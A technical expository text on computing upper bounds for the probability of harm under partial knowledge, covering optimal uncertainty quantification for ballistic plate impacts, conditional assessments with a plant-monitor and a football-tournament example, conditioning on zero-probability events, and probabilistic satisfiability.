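### What each assumption is worth

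A standard tool for this problem is McDiarmid's inequality. It bounds how often a function of independent inputs falls far below its average, using only the largest change that each input can cause on its own. For the hole area, these *sensitivities* are 8.86 mm² for thickness, 7.20 for speed and 4.17 for obliquity, and the inequality gives

$$P(H=0)\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{2\times 5.5^2}{8.86^2+7.20^2+4.17^2}\right)=0.664.$$

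Owhadi and colleagues compare this with the upper probabilities they obtain from the same facts and from stronger ones. Each of the last three rows adds one fact to the row with the full formula.

| Assumptions | Upper probability of failure | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, average area, sensitivities (McDiarmid's inequality) | 66.4% | |
| The same, with the sharpest bound | 43.7% | Full use of the same facts |
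| Independence, average area, full formula | 37.9% | Excludes plates that behave unlike the formula |
| Full formula and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% | Excludes a low speed on every shot |
| Full formula and a median obliquity of 15° | 36.5% | Excludes head-on hits on every shot |
| Full formula and an obliquity of exactly 30° | 28.0% | Excludes head-on hits altogether |

The fall from 66.4% to 43.7% needs no new information, and the smaller figure is easy to derive. Imagine a plate with no hole when thickness and speed are both unfavourable. A favourable thickness adds 8.86 mm² to the hole, and a favourable speed adds 7.20. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that thickness and speed are unfavourable. The probability of failure is $xy$, and an average area of 5.5 requires

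$$8.86\,x+7.20\,y=8.86+7.20-5.5=10.56.$$

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each term is 5.28. This gives $x=0.596$, $y=0.733$ and $xy=0.437$. Owhadi and colleagues prove that no other function with these sensitivities has a higher probability of failure.

This imaginary plate can have a hole of 16.06 mm², but the real formula never gives a hole larger than 9.49 mm². Knowing the formula therefore lowers the bound to 37.9%.

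If the three inputs were uniformly distributed over their ranges, which is a much stronger assumption than any of the assessments, the probability of failure would be only 3.8%.

### Why independence is not a linear constraint

Without independence, the problem is a linear program over the joint distribution of the three inputs, as it was for the tank. Its certificate is $1-H/9.49$, which equals 1 when there is no hole and is never negative. Since the average hole area is at least 5.5, the probability of failure is at most $1-5.5/9.49$, or 42.0%. In the worst case, 42% of shots are slow and hit the thickest plates, and the other 58% make the largest possible hole by hitting plates about 1.73 mm thick at 2.8 km/s.

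Independence excludes this arrangement, because if some shots are fast and some plates are thick, fast shots must sometimes hit thick plates. No set of linear constraints on the joint distribution can express independence. If two distributions satisfy a linear constraint, any mixture of them does too, but mixing can destroy independence. Suppose that in one distribution every shot is slow and every plate is thick, and in another every shot is fast and every plate is thin. The inputs are independent in both, since neither input varies. In an equal mixture of the two, they are dependent, because slow shots always hit thick plates and fast shots always hit thin ones.

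McKerns, Owhadi and colleagues (2010), in *The optimal uncertainty algorithm in the mystic framework*, write out the resulting objective. If the inputs take the values $h_i$, $\theta_j$ and $v_k$ with probabilities $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$, then

$$P(H=0)=\sum_{i,j,k}a_i\,b_j\,c_k\,\mathbf 1[H(h_i,\theta_j,v_k)=0].$$

Each term is a product of three unknowns, and the constraint on the average area contains the same products. Similarly, independence between the three safeguards set one unknown equal to a product of others.

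Every row of the study's table assumes independence. If only the sensitivities are known, the hole area can vary by at most $8.86+7.20+4.17=20.23$ mm², so the bound without independence is $1-5.5/20.23$.

| What is known about the plate | Without independence | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities only | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Full formula | 42.0% | 37.9% |

Independence matters far less once the formula is known. An engineer who doubts that speed and thickness are independent could then drop the assumption, and the upper probability of harm would rise by about four percentage points.

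### From all distributions to two points per input

The search still covers every possible distribution of each input. Owhadi and colleagues prove a *reduction theorem* that makes the search finite. They do this by changing one input at a time.

If we start with any distribution that satisfies the assessments and hold the distributions of obliquity and speed fixed, the probability of failure and the average hole area are both linear in the distribution of thickness. Finding the worst distribution of thickness is therefore a linear program. It has one assessed average, so two point masses are enough, by the counting argument that limited worst cases to $m+1$ worlds. The average has both a floor and a ceiling, but they count as one assessment because the average cannot be at both.

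We can replace the distribution of thickness with the two-point one. The assessments still hold, and the probability of failure is at least as high as before, or as close to that as we like if the program has no exact maximum. We then do the same for obliquity and then for speed, each time holding the distributions of the other two inputs fixed, so all three distributions end up with at most two point masses each.

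In general, with $n'$ assessments that involve several inputs and $n_i$ that involve only input $i$, input $i$ needs at most $n'+n_i+1$ point masses. Specifying a median speed adds an assessment on speed alone, so speed then needs at most three point masses. The theorem does not require the formula to be continuous.

For the plate, this leaves nine unknowns: two positions and one free probability for each input. The search by Owhadi and colleagues found a worst case that is simpler still:

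| Input | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Thickness | 1.524 mm with probability 0.621, 2.667 mm with probability 0.379 |
| Speed | 2.289 km/s |
| Obliquity | 0° |

The speed equals the ballistic limit of the thickest plates, so they stop every ball. The thinnest plates have holes of 8.85 mm², so for the average to be 5.5 mm², at least $5.5/8.85=62.1\%$ of the plates must be the thinnest. Allowing the search five points per input gave the same distribution.

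The worst case has head-on hits even though a slanted hit is less likely to pierce a plate. This is because a slant also makes the holes in thin plates smaller, so more thin plates are needed to keep the average hole area at 5.5 mm². At 30°, for instance, the thickest plate stops balls of up to 2.505 km/s, but at that speed the hole in the thinnest plate is only 7.64 mm². The probability of failure is then $1-5.5/7.64$, the 28.0% in the table. With a median of 15°, half the shots can be head-on and the rest at 15°. The average hole in the thinnest plate is then 8.66 mm², which gives 36.5%.

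### When the search stops too soon

Independence makes the problem nonlinear, so the search has no dual certificate to prove its answer. Owhadi and colleagues state as a theorem that two points per input are enough, but they describe 37.9% as the output of an algorithm. That algorithm, differential evolution, keeps a population of trial distributions and creates new ones by adding scaled differences between existing ones. McKerns and colleagues used a population of 40 and about 15,300 evaluations of the formula.

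If the search stops at a *local optimum*, a point that small changes cannot improve, the reported bound on harm is too low.

This can happen even if every step is exact. Consider a method that fixes the distributions of two inputs, solves the linear program for the third, and repeats this for each input in turn until nothing improves. If it starts with every shot at 30° and 2.505 km/s, the program for thickness gives 28.0%. Changing only the speed cannot raise this figure, because the thickest plates already stop every ball, and changing only the obliquity cannot raise it either. The method therefore stops at 28.0%. Reaching 37.9% requires lowering the speed and the obliquity together.

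The study seems to contain an example, in which Owhadi and colleagues ask whether it would be worth measuring the share of shots with a speed of at least 2.45 km/s. For several limits on the probability of failure, they search for the largest share at which that probability could still exceed the limit. A measured share above that value would prove the system safe by that limit.

| Limit on the probability of failure | Largest share of fast shots found among unsafe distributions |
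|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.599 |

One distribution contradicts all three results. Every shot has a speed of 2.45 km/s and an obliquity of 26.22°, and the plate is 2.667 mm thick with probability 0.305 and 1.524 mm thick otherwise. The ballistic limit of the thick plates is just above 2.45 km/s, so they stop every ball. The holes in the thin plates have an area of 7.92 mm², which makes the average over all shots 5.50 mm². All the assessments hold, the probability of failure is 30.5%, and the share of fast shots is 1. The correct value is therefore 1 in every row, and we could never use the measurement to certify the system at any of these limits.

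The published 0.900 and 0.800 are the values for head-on shots, which pierce every plate at 2.45 km/s or more. Owhadi and colleagues' search probably stayed at zero obliquity. They ran it for ten times as many iterations as it usually needed, but extra iterations don't help a search that has converged to the wrong point. The same distribution has a median speed of 2.45 km/s, so the 30.0% in the earlier table is also slightly too low, unless their code defined the median differently.

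The certificate for the program without independence guards against such errors because it also covers independent inputs. For the full formula, it proves that the upper probability is at most 42.0%, and the distribution the search found proves that it is at least 37.9%. If a regulator's limit lies outside this range, we can tell whether the upper probability exceeds it even if the search missed the true optimum.

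### Inputs whose uncertainty does not affect the bound

Owhadi and colleagues found that reducing the uncertainty in an input need not lower the upper probability of failure, although engineers usually expect less uncertainty about any input to mean less uncertainty about failure.

Obliquity is an example, even when only the sensitivities are known. Add it to the imaginary plate, with probability $z$ of being unfavourable. The probability of failure is now $xyz$, and the average area requires

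$$8.86\,x+7.20\,y+4.17\,z=20.23-5.5=14.73.$$

If the three terms were equal, each would be 4.91, but the obliquity term can't exceed 4.17 because $z$ is at most 1. In the worst case, $z$ is therefore 1 and obliquity is always unfavourable. This leaves the earlier problem with two inputs, so the bound stays at 43.7% even if the sensitivity to obliquity falls to 0.

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the sensitivities of the two inputs and $a$ the distance from the average to the failure threshold. If $D_1\ge D_2+a$, the upper probability is $1-a/D_1$, and reducing $D_2$ does not change it.

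The same thing happens with the full formula, where the worst case has a single speed and a single obliquity. Guaranteeing that every shot is within 5° of head-on would leave the bound at 37.9%, and so would any narrower range of speeds that included 2.289 km/s. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that thickness is the input to control.

This result is about the bound, and obliquity can still affect how often real shots fail. Limiting obliquity to small angles doesn't change the bound, but learning that it is exactly 30° lowers the bound by ten points.

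### Moments on parts of an input's range

Engineers sometimes know more about part of an input's range than about the whole. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, Jin and Sun (2025) divide each input's range into $K$ equal parts and assume that the probability of each part and the first $r$ moments of the input within it are known. They also assume that the inputs are independent. By the reduction theorem, each part needs $r+1$ point masses, so each input needs $K(r+1)$.

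With $r=0$, only the probabilities of the parts are known. For a single input, the upper probability of failure is the total probability of the parts that overlap the failure region. For example, Jin and Sun take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at −5 and 5, and define failure as a value of at least 0.7. The true probability of failure is 0.242. With two, four or eight parts, the upper probability is 0.5, because 0.7 always lies in a part that starts at 0. Dividing the range more finely lowers the upper probability only if it separates safe values from failures.

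Jin and Sun show that this case matches evidence theory, an older way of representing partial knowledge. For several inputs, their formula multiplies together one such total for each input. They derive it from independence, but it also requires each input to have a failure range that doesn't depend on the other inputs. The steel plate doesn't meet this condition, because the range of dangerous thicknesses depends on the projectile's speed.

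In Jin and Sun's engineering example, a steel ball hits a 3.5 mm thick magnesium alloy plate at 200 m/s. The plate fails if its back face bulges by 1.01 cm or more. The uncertain inputs are the five constants of the Johnson–Cook model, which describes how a metal's strength depends on strain, strain rate and temperature. One simulation takes 333 seconds, so they ran 5,400 of them and trained a neural network to predict the bulge. Its typical error on held-out simulations was below 0.0002 cm.

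They computed the probabilities and moments from distributions they chose, so they could compare the bounds with the true probability of failure, 0.2297. The table gives the upper bounds.

| Facts about each part of the range | 1 part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.0000 | 0.7500 | 0.4375 | 0.3272 |
| Probability and mean | 0.6395 | 0.4238 | 0.3062 | 0.2603 |
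| Probability, mean and second moment | 0.5622 | 0.3300 | 0.2784 | 0.2480 |

With the most information, the lower bound is 0.2101, so the probability of failure lies in an interval less than 0.04 wide. If the range is not divided, the mean and second moment of each input give an upper bound of 0.5622.

Jin and Sun also compare using more parts with using means when the number of search variables is the same, and neither is always preferable. For the magnesium plate, four parts without means give a bound of 0.4375 and two parts with means give 0.4238, so the choice hardly matters. In an artificial problem with five inputs, the same two choices give 0.8839 and 0.6229, so means are clearly better there.

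The search has many variables, and the constraints are hard to satisfy. Jin and Sun avoid the constraints by using *canonical moments*, which give the position of each moment within the range that the lower moments allow. Any choice of the higher canonical moments between 0 and 1 produces point masses that match the assessed facts exactly. With eight parts and two moments, however, one evaluation of the probability of failure covers $24^5$ combinations of inputs, or nearly eight million. In such cases Jin and Sun estimate the probability from 50,000 random samples.

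Three of the bounds in the table, 0.2784, 0.2603 and 0.2480, are estimated from samples, and the sampling error of one such estimate is about 0.002. Jin and Sun also use differential evolution, which does not guarantee a global optimum, so even the smallest bounds may be too low.

### A neural network in place of the failure test

Differential evolution needs many trials because failure is a yes/no outcome. A small change in an input usually leaves the outcome the same, which provides no information about where to search next. Sun and Liu (2022), in *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method*, studied impacts on the same magnesium alloy and replaced the yes/no test with a neural network trained on simulated impacts. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly from safe inputs to failures, so the search can use gradient descent to adjust the positions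 and probabilities of the point masses.

They add a penalty to the objective for any violation of the assessed moments. Jin and Sun report that such penalties cause substantial numerical errors when there are many moments, because the penalty terms dominate the objective. Sun and Liu also warn that gradient descent may not reach the global optimum, so they repeat each calculation about 50 times from random starting points and select the best result. This makes a poor local optimum less likely, but all 50 runs could still miss the worst case.

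Their formulation places the point masses on whole combinations of inputs and does not require independence, so the underlying problem is a linear program. They do not take advantage of this. With $K$ assessed averages, the dual has only $K+1$ unknowns, however many inputs there are, and a certificate could prove an upper bound, as it did for the tank. Checking the certificate would be the hard part, because the inequality must hold for every combination of inputs. For the five constants of the magnesium model, the check is a search over five dimensions. It has to use the real failure test, because the network's errors would otherwise carry over into the proof.

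## What conditional probabilities imply: a tournament forecast

An engineer may know how likely harm is under a particular condition without knowing how likely it is overall. In a fictitious plant, a monitor watches each production run and can stop it. Let $B$ be the event that the monitor is offline during a run, and suppose the engineers put the probability of harm given $B$ at no more than 0.1. As with any ceiling on a conditional probability, multiplying by $P(B)$ turns this into a linear constraint:

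$$P(H\cap B)\le 0.1\,P(B),\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.9\,P(H\cap B)-0.1\,P(B\text{ without }H)\le 0.$$

If $P(B)=0$, the constraint reads $0\le 0$ and restricts nothing. This is harmless in the plant but causes serious trouble later in the section.

Suppose the monitor is also offline on at most 2% of runs. The upper probability of harm under the two assessments is 1, because neither limits how often harm occurs while the monitor is working. A distribution in which the monitor always works and every run ends in harm satisfies both.

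Adding the assessment that harm has probability at most 0.001 when the monitor is working brings the upper probability down to

$$0.1\times 0.02+0.001\times 0.98=0.00298.$$

The certificate has a constant of 0.001, with multipliers of 1 on each conditional assessment and 0.099 on the probability of $B$. The weighted sum equals the harm indicator in all four worlds, which is 1 in the two with harm and 0 in the two without it.

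Halving the 0.1 to 0.05 would lower the bound to 0.00198, and halving the 2% would lower it to 0.00199. Halving the 0.001 would lower it only to 0.00249. Without a ceiling on the probability that the monitor is offline, the bound would be 0.1, the larger of the two conditional ceilings.

### Twenty-seven results and five ties

Walley and colleagues illustrate conditional assessments with a football tournament. Teams X, Y and Z play each other once, with two points for a win and one for a draw. The team with the most points wins, with ties broken by goals scored and then, if necessary, at random. Each match can end in three ways, so there are 27 possible sets of results. A forecaster who thinks Z is the weakest team gives a precise probability to each set.

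X wins outright in seven of the 27 cases, which have total probability 0.325. In another five, with total probability 0.205, X ties and could win on a tie-break. The probability that X wins the tournament therefore lies between 0.325 and 0.53.

The forecaster then bounds X's chance of winning each tie, adding ten assessments. The last column of the table gives each bound multiplied by the probability of its tie.

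| Results | Teams level on points | Probability | X's chance of winning the tie | Contribution to X's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y beats X, X beats Z, Z beats Y | all three | 0.04 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.0240 to 0.0400 |
| Three draws | all three | 0.035 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.0350 |
| X draws with Y, both beat Z | X and Y | 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0175 to 0.0525 |
| X beats Y, Z beats X, Y beats Z | all three | 0.04 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.0160 to 0.0260 |
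| X beats Y, X draws with Z, Z beats Y | X and Z | 0.02 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.0130 to 0.0160 |
| **Total** | | **0.205** | | **0.0705 to 0.1695** |

Adding 0.325 puts X's chance between 0.3955 and 0.4945. The ten bounds cut the width of the interval from 0.205 to 0.099, even though they are loose and those for three draws contain no information. Most of the remaining width comes from three draws and the tie between X and Y, which contribute 0.035 each. A forecaster who wanted a narrower interval could consider those two next.

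The linear program has 32 worlds, since each tie splits into one in which X wins and one in which it doesn't, but it isn't needed here. The 27 results are mutually exclusive and one of them must happen, so adding up the products gives the exact bounds. This shortcut fails when the conditions overlap or don't cover every case, as in the plant before the third assessment. Walley and colleagues concede that even a well-informed forecaster would find 27 precise probabilities hard to assess.

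### Questions that are themselves conditional

Someone might instead ask how likely harm is given that $B$ has happened. The objective is now the ratio $P(H\cap B)/P(B)$, and both its numerator and its denominator vary over the credal set. Cozman, in *Algorithms for Conditioning on Events of Zero Lower Probability*, uses a standard rescaling, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, to turn this into one linear program. Divide the probability of every world by $P(B)$ and call the result $x(\omega)$. The ratio becomes a plain sum, and the program is

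$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{\omega\in H\cap B}x(\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\omega x(\omega)\,(g_i(\omega)-b_i)\le 0,\quad \sum_{\omega\in B}x(\omega)=1,\quad x(\omega)\ge 0.$$

The $x(\omega)$ no longer sum to 1 over all worlds. Their total is $1/P(B)$, and dividing by it recovers the worst-case distribution.

*Polyhedral Lower Previsions*, a documentation page for the Python library improb, works through the Monty Hall problem as a small example. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks the first, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Suppose he opens the second. If the prize is behind the third door, he has to open the second, so the probability that the prize is behind the third and he opens the second is 1/3. If the prize is behind the first door, he can open either of the others, so the probability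 $q$ that the prize is behind the first and he opens the second can be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. Given that he opens the second door, the chance that the contestant's door wins is $q/(q+1/3)$, which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Switching is therefore at least as good as staying, however the host chooses.

In the tournament, one can ask how likely it is that X lost a match, given that it won the tournament. This can happen only in the first and fourth ties of the table. The ratio is largest when X's chances in those two are at their ceilings and its chances in the other three are at their floors:

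$$\frac{0.040+0.026}{0.325+0.040+0.026+0+0.0175+0.013}=\frac{0.066}{0.4215}\approx 0.157.$$

The smallest value is $0.040/0.4685$, or 0.085. Dividing the largest numerator, 0.066, by X's lowest chance of winning, 0.3955, gives 0.167. This is a valid upper bound, but no distribution reaches it, because 0.066 and 0.3955 occur under different probabilities for the same ties.

The dual program for a conditional question searches for the smallest number $u$ for which some multipliers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ satisfy

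$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(g_i(\omega)-b_i)\ \ge\ 1_B(\omega)\,(1_H(\omega)-u)\quad\text{in every world }\omega.$$

Averaging both sides over any distribution in the credal set gives $0\ge P(H\cap B)-u\,P(B)$. If $P(B)$ is positive, dividing by it shows that the probability of harm given $B$ is at most $u$. If $P(B)$ is zero, the inequality becomes $0\ge 0$, which puts no bound on the probability of harm given $B$.

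### A conditioning event that may have probability zero

Walley and colleagues show how badly this can go with five events, $A_1$ to $A_5$, that can occur in any combination. The assessments are:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.6 |
| $A_2$, or not $A_1$ | 0.4 |
| $A_2$ or $A_3$ | 0.8 |
| $A_3$ and $A_4$ | 0.3 |
| $A_5$, or not $A_4$ | 0.5 |
| $A_2$ or $A_5$ | 0.6 |

The single program gives correct bounds on many probabilities involving these events. For example, the probability of $A_3$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability of $A_4$ given $A_3$ is between 0.375 and 0.75.

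Let $B$ be the event that $A_1$ and $A_2$ agree, meaning that both occur or neither does. The first two assessments imply that $A_1$ without $A_2$ has probability 0.6, the same as $A_1$ itself, so the probability that both occur is 0. The single program therefore gives an upper probability of 0 for both occurring given $B$.

The correct upper probability is 1. The six assessments allow $A_2$ to occur exactly when $A_1$ does not, in which case $B$ has probability 0. The assessments then place no limit on probabilities conditional on $B$. If "both occur" were a harmful event, the program would give an upper probability of harm of 0, although the natural extension is vacuous.

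$B$ cannot be ignored as impossible, either. Its lower probability is 0, but its upper probability is 0.3 because the last two assessments require $A_2$ to have probability at least 0.1.

The certificate for the wrong answer shows what is going on. Put a multiplier of 1 on the ceilings of the first two assessments. The sum is

$$(1_{A_1}-0.6)+(1_{A_2\text{ or not }A_1}-0.4),$$

which equals 1 when both events occur and 0 in every other world. This satisfies the dual constraints with $u=0$, but with no room to spare in the worlds outside $B$. If both ceilings rise by some tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the sum in those worlds is $-2\varepsilon$, and the certificate fails.

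The answer of 0 therefore depends on two probabilities adding up to exactly 1. If the second were 0.401 instead of 0.4, the probability of both events occurring would be 0.001. The other part of $B$ could still have probability 0, so even the single program would return an upper probability of 1.

The same problem can arise at a plant when someone enters a probability of exactly 0 for harm because nobody has ever seen any. If the probability of a fault has no positive lower bound, the single program then gives an upper probability of 0 for harm given a fault. If someone instead enters an upper bound of one in a billion for harm, it gives an upper probability of 1.

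One argument for the single program's answer is that it considers only distributions that give $B$ a positive probability, and once $B$ has happened, a distribution that gave it probability 0 looks refuted. When the upper probability of $B$ is positive, this rule is called *regular extension*. *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* points out that natural and regular extension both generalise Bayesian updating and can differ when $B$ has a lower probability of 0 and a positive upper probability. For a bound on harm, natural extension is the safer choice, because it doesn't let a rounding in the third decimal place produce a guarantee.

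### The direct algorithm

Walley and colleagues define the natural extension so that its certificates remain valid when the assessments are loosened slightly. An upper bound $u$ is therefore allowed only if the dual constraints still hold after every ceiling is raised by some $\varepsilon>0$. The correct upper probability is the infimum of the allowed values of $u$.

Their exact method first finds the assessments that can bear on $B$, then solves the single program with only those. Let $B_i$ be the event on which the $i$-th assessment is conditional, or the set of all worlds if it is unconditional. Let $g_i$ be the quantity whose average the $i$-th assessment caps at 0, which is 0 outside $B_i$.

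1. Start with all the assessments.
2. Solve a linear program that looks only at worlds outside $B$. Its unknowns are a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ and a number $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1 for each assessment still on the list. Maximise the sum of the $\tau_i$, subject to $\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(\omega)\ge\sum_i\tau_i 1_{B_i}(\omega)$ in each of these worlds.
3. Each $\tau_i$ comes out as either 0 or 1. Drop the assessments with $\tau_i=0$. If this removes some but not all of them, return to step 2.
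4. Solve the single program for harm given $B$ with the assessments that are left.

With $k$ one-sided assessments, steps 2 and 3 take at most $k$ linear programs, since each repetition shortens the list. An assessment stays on the list exactly when $B$ has positive lower probability given that $B$ or $B_i$ happens. The method drops an assessment if its conditioning event $B_i$ could be infinitely more likely than $B$, because such an assessment can hold whatever happens inside $B$.

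In the example with five events, every assessment is unconditional and $B$ has lower probability 0. The first program therefore sets every $\tau_i$ to 0, the list is empty, and the final program returns the vacuous bound of 1. If the analyst had also assessed that both events occur with probability at most 0.2 given $B$, the method would keep this assessment, because it is conditional on $B$, and return 0.2.

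#### When one program is enough

The single program is exact for any unconditional probability, such as the probability of harm in the plant or of X winning the tournament. It is also exact whenever the assessments imply that $B$ has positive probability, which one can check by first computing the lower probability of $B$. A weaker condition is also sufficient: $B$ has positive lower probability given that $B$ or at least one of the $B_i$ happens. This is always true if $B$ contains every $B_i$.

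An event can have lower probability 0 even when every assessment is precise and positive. All 27 results of the tournament have positive probability, so conditioning on any of them is safe. But the event that X scores more goals than either other team may or may not occur under each result, so its lower probability is 0.

The single program can give the right value even when $B$ has lower probability 0. It does so exactly when some distribution with $P(B)>0$ reaches the true upper probability. For instance, a result of 1 must be correct, because the program never overestimates the upper probability.

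#### A shortcut with a small number

For practical work, Walley and colleagues recommend the simpler method of loosening every assessment by a fixed small $\varepsilon$ and solving one program. They used values of $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-10}$. In the example with five events, every $\varepsilon$ they tried from 0.1 down to $10^{-7}$ gives the correct upper probability of 1, and only $\varepsilon=0$ gives 0.

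With a positive $\varepsilon$, the shortcut never gives an upper probability that is too low, so any error is on the safe side. Solving the program with $\varepsilon=0$ as well gives a lower bound on the correct upper probability. If the two answers agree, they equal the correct value.

Walley and colleagues also constructed an example in which an $\varepsilon$ that looks small enough gives the wrong answer. It has six assessments along a chain of nested events, stated as simple fractions or to two decimal places. The true upper probability is 1/16, but the program gives 1 with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and is almost exact with $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$. The program with $\varepsilon=0$ also gives 1/16, so an analyst who compared that answer with the one for $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ would have known to try a smaller value or use the exact method.

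Cozman is less comfortable with the shortcut because a solver's rounding error can erase a tiny $\varepsilon$. When he ran the example with five events on a textbook simplex routine in 64-bit arithmetic, the routine wrongly reported that the program was unbounded.

### Layers of distributions, and a single tableau

Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava handle zero probabilities on the primal side, with a sequence of distributions, or layers. The first layer covers all worlds. Each later layer covers only worlds to which all earlier layers give probability 0, and the sequence continues until every conditioning event has positive probability in some layer. Probabilities conditional on an event are the ordinary ratios within its layer.

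*A simplified algorithm for inference by lower conditional probabilities* (Capotorti and Vantaggi, 2001) describes how to compute bounds this way. At each layer, the procedure tries to give $B$ probability 0. If it succeeds, it moves on to the next layer and keeps only the assessments whose conditioning events also had probability 0. Otherwise, it sets the probability of $B$ to 1 and finds the largest and smallest probability of harm. For the five events, the first layer satisfies all six assessments with $P(B)=0$. No assessment is left for the second layer, so harm can have any probability from 0 to 1.

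This approach must also check that each assessed bound is attained by some distribution, so it runs a separate sequence for each bound. With $n$ conditional events, each bounded above and below, there are $2n$ sequences. Capotorti and Vantaggi reduce this to $1+2(n-k)$ if $k$ of the probabilities are precise. The tournament then needs 11 sequences instead of 64.

The number of worlds is a bigger problem. Each assessed event can be true, false or not applicable because its condition fails, so $n$ assessments can generate up to $3^n$ worlds. Capotorti and Vantaggi avoid listing many of them by exploiting zero probabilities. If a small group of assessments can hold on worlds where none of the other conditions applies, they can set that group aside by checking only the logical relations between the events. This check doesn't use a solver, so it also avoids rounding errors.

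The direct algorithm doesn't need a separate sequence for each assessment. Walley and colleagues prove that it never solves more programs than an earlier method by Pelessoni and Vicig, which also searches over unknown probabilities. They don't compare its running time with that of Coletti and Scozzafava's method.

Cozman's method starts from the single program's dual solution and continues with the same *tableau*, the table of coefficients that the simplex method updates at each step. It then searches for worlds outside $B$ where the dual constraint holds with equality even though an assessment with a positive multiplier applies. Any loosening would invalidate the certificate in these worlds, such as those in which exactly one of $A_1$ and $A_2$ occurs. If there are no such worlds, the single program's answer is the natural extension.

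Otherwise, he checks whether other multipliers could create some slack in such a world, which usually takes a few more simplex steps, called pivots. If no multipliers can, he sets the multipliers of the assessments that apply there to 0, solves again from the current table, and repeats. The final value is the natural extension.

The method is appealing because conditioning events usually have positive probability, and it then takes hardly more computation than solving the single program. It also avoids adding the unknowns $\tau_i$ and starting each program from scratch. Cozman left the comparison of running times to later work, so the only support for the method's speed is its design.

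### A contradiction that lowers the bound

Zero probabilities can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a second team of engineers studies the plant and concludes that harm has probability at least 0.2 when the monitor is offline, while the first team's ceiling of 0.1 stays on the list. The two constraints are

$$0.2\,P(B)\ \le\ P(H\cap B)\ \le\ 0.1\,P(B),$$

and they hold together only if $P(B)=0$. The credal set is not empty, so the test for sure loss finds nothing wrong. The program simply concludes that the monitor is never offline, and the upper probability of harm falls from 0.00298 to 0.001. A warning that the plant is more dangerous has made it look three times safer.

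Walley and colleagues call this *uniform loss*. An opponent can combine bets so that the forecaster loses money whenever any of them goes ahead, but the loss is not certain because the bets are off if $B$ doesn't happen. In the tournament, they add an assessment that X wins with probability at most 0.5, given that either the first or the last tie in the table occurs. This conflicts with the assessments that X's probability of winning is at least 0.6 given the first tie and at least 0.65 given the last. With only the bounds on ties, the sure-loss test doesn't detect the conflict, but it does once the forecaster also gives the first tie its probability of 0.04.

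The direct algorithm can also find such conflicts. Running steps 1 to 3 with $B$ as the empty event makes the constraints cover every world. If any assessments remain, they incur uniform loss. In the plant example, the 0.1 and 0.2 assessments remain. This check should come before any calculation of harm from conditional assessments.

### Software

The improb library implements the exact algorithm, including the check for uniform loss. On the example with five events, it returns a lower probability of 0 that $A_1$ and $A_2$ do not both occur given $B$, which is equivalent to the correct upper probability of 1 that both occur. It can calculate in exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem that Cozman met. Troffaes and Hable refer readers to the library in *Computation*, a chapter of a textbook on imprecise probabilities. But Troffaes (2014), in *Improb*, calls it suitable for toy problems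 and says that its last public release was in 2011. His installation instructions are for Python 2.7, which its developers no longer support.

Check-Coherence is a Windows program for Coletti and Scozzafava's approach, with a graphical interface for entering events, logical relations and probability bounds. According to Capotorti and Vantaggi's *Short introduction to the software package "Check-Coherence"* (2005), it tests a set of assessments for coherence and extends them to a new conditional event. It was written for 32-bit Windows, and they last tested it on Windows XP. *Algorithms for the Extension of Precise and Imprecise Conditional Probability Assessments* (Biazzo, 2000) describes a set of procedures for the algebra system Maple V.

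Anyone starting today may find it easier to write the program for an ordinary linear programming solver and run it twice, once with $\varepsilon=0$ and once with a small positive $\varepsilon$. If the answers differ, the direct algorithm can be implemented with a short loop around the same solver.

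## Hundreds of sentences: solving programs too large to write down

The football tournament needed 32 worlds, few enough to list by hand. But the number of worlds doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so a system with 140 such facts has up to $2^{140}$ worlds, or about $10^{42}$. Engineers can easily reach that size when they write what they know as logical sentences, such as "if the main pump stops, the backup starts", and assign each a probability. The linear program then has only one constraint per sentence but one unknown per world, which is more unknowns than any computer can store.

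### Probabilities on logical sentences

A list of sentences is satisfiable if some world makes all of them true. In *probabilistic satisfiability*, each sentence is assigned a probability, and the problem is to decide whether any distribution over the worlds gives every sentence its probability. If one does, a second problem is to find the highest probability that such a distribution can give a further sentence. For the sentence "harm occurs", that maximum is the upper probability of harm. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, survey methods for both problems and note that allowing ranges instead of exact probabilities adds little difficulty.

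Finger and De Bona give a small example in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*. Every night at least two of three friends are at a bar, but each friend claims to be there on only 60% of nights. The claims imply an average of 1.8 friends at the bar, and the average must be at least 2, so the three claims cannot all be true, although any two of them can be.

Hansen and colleagues describe two ways to repair such a list, both of which also work on a large scale. The first widens the stated probabilities by the smallest possible total. Here that total is 0.2, reached for example by letting each friend's figure rise to 2/3. The second drops as few sentences as possible, which here means any one of the three claims.

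### Why the problem is hard

Probabilistic satisfiability is *NP-complete*. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

A solution is quick to check because it needs few worlds. By the counting argument for worst-case distributions, $m$ sentences need at most $m+1$ worlds, however many possible worlds there are. Finger and De Bona also show that the probabilities of these worlds need only a modest number of digits. Finding a solution is hard because plain satisfiability, which is known to be hard, is the special case in which every sentence has probability 1.

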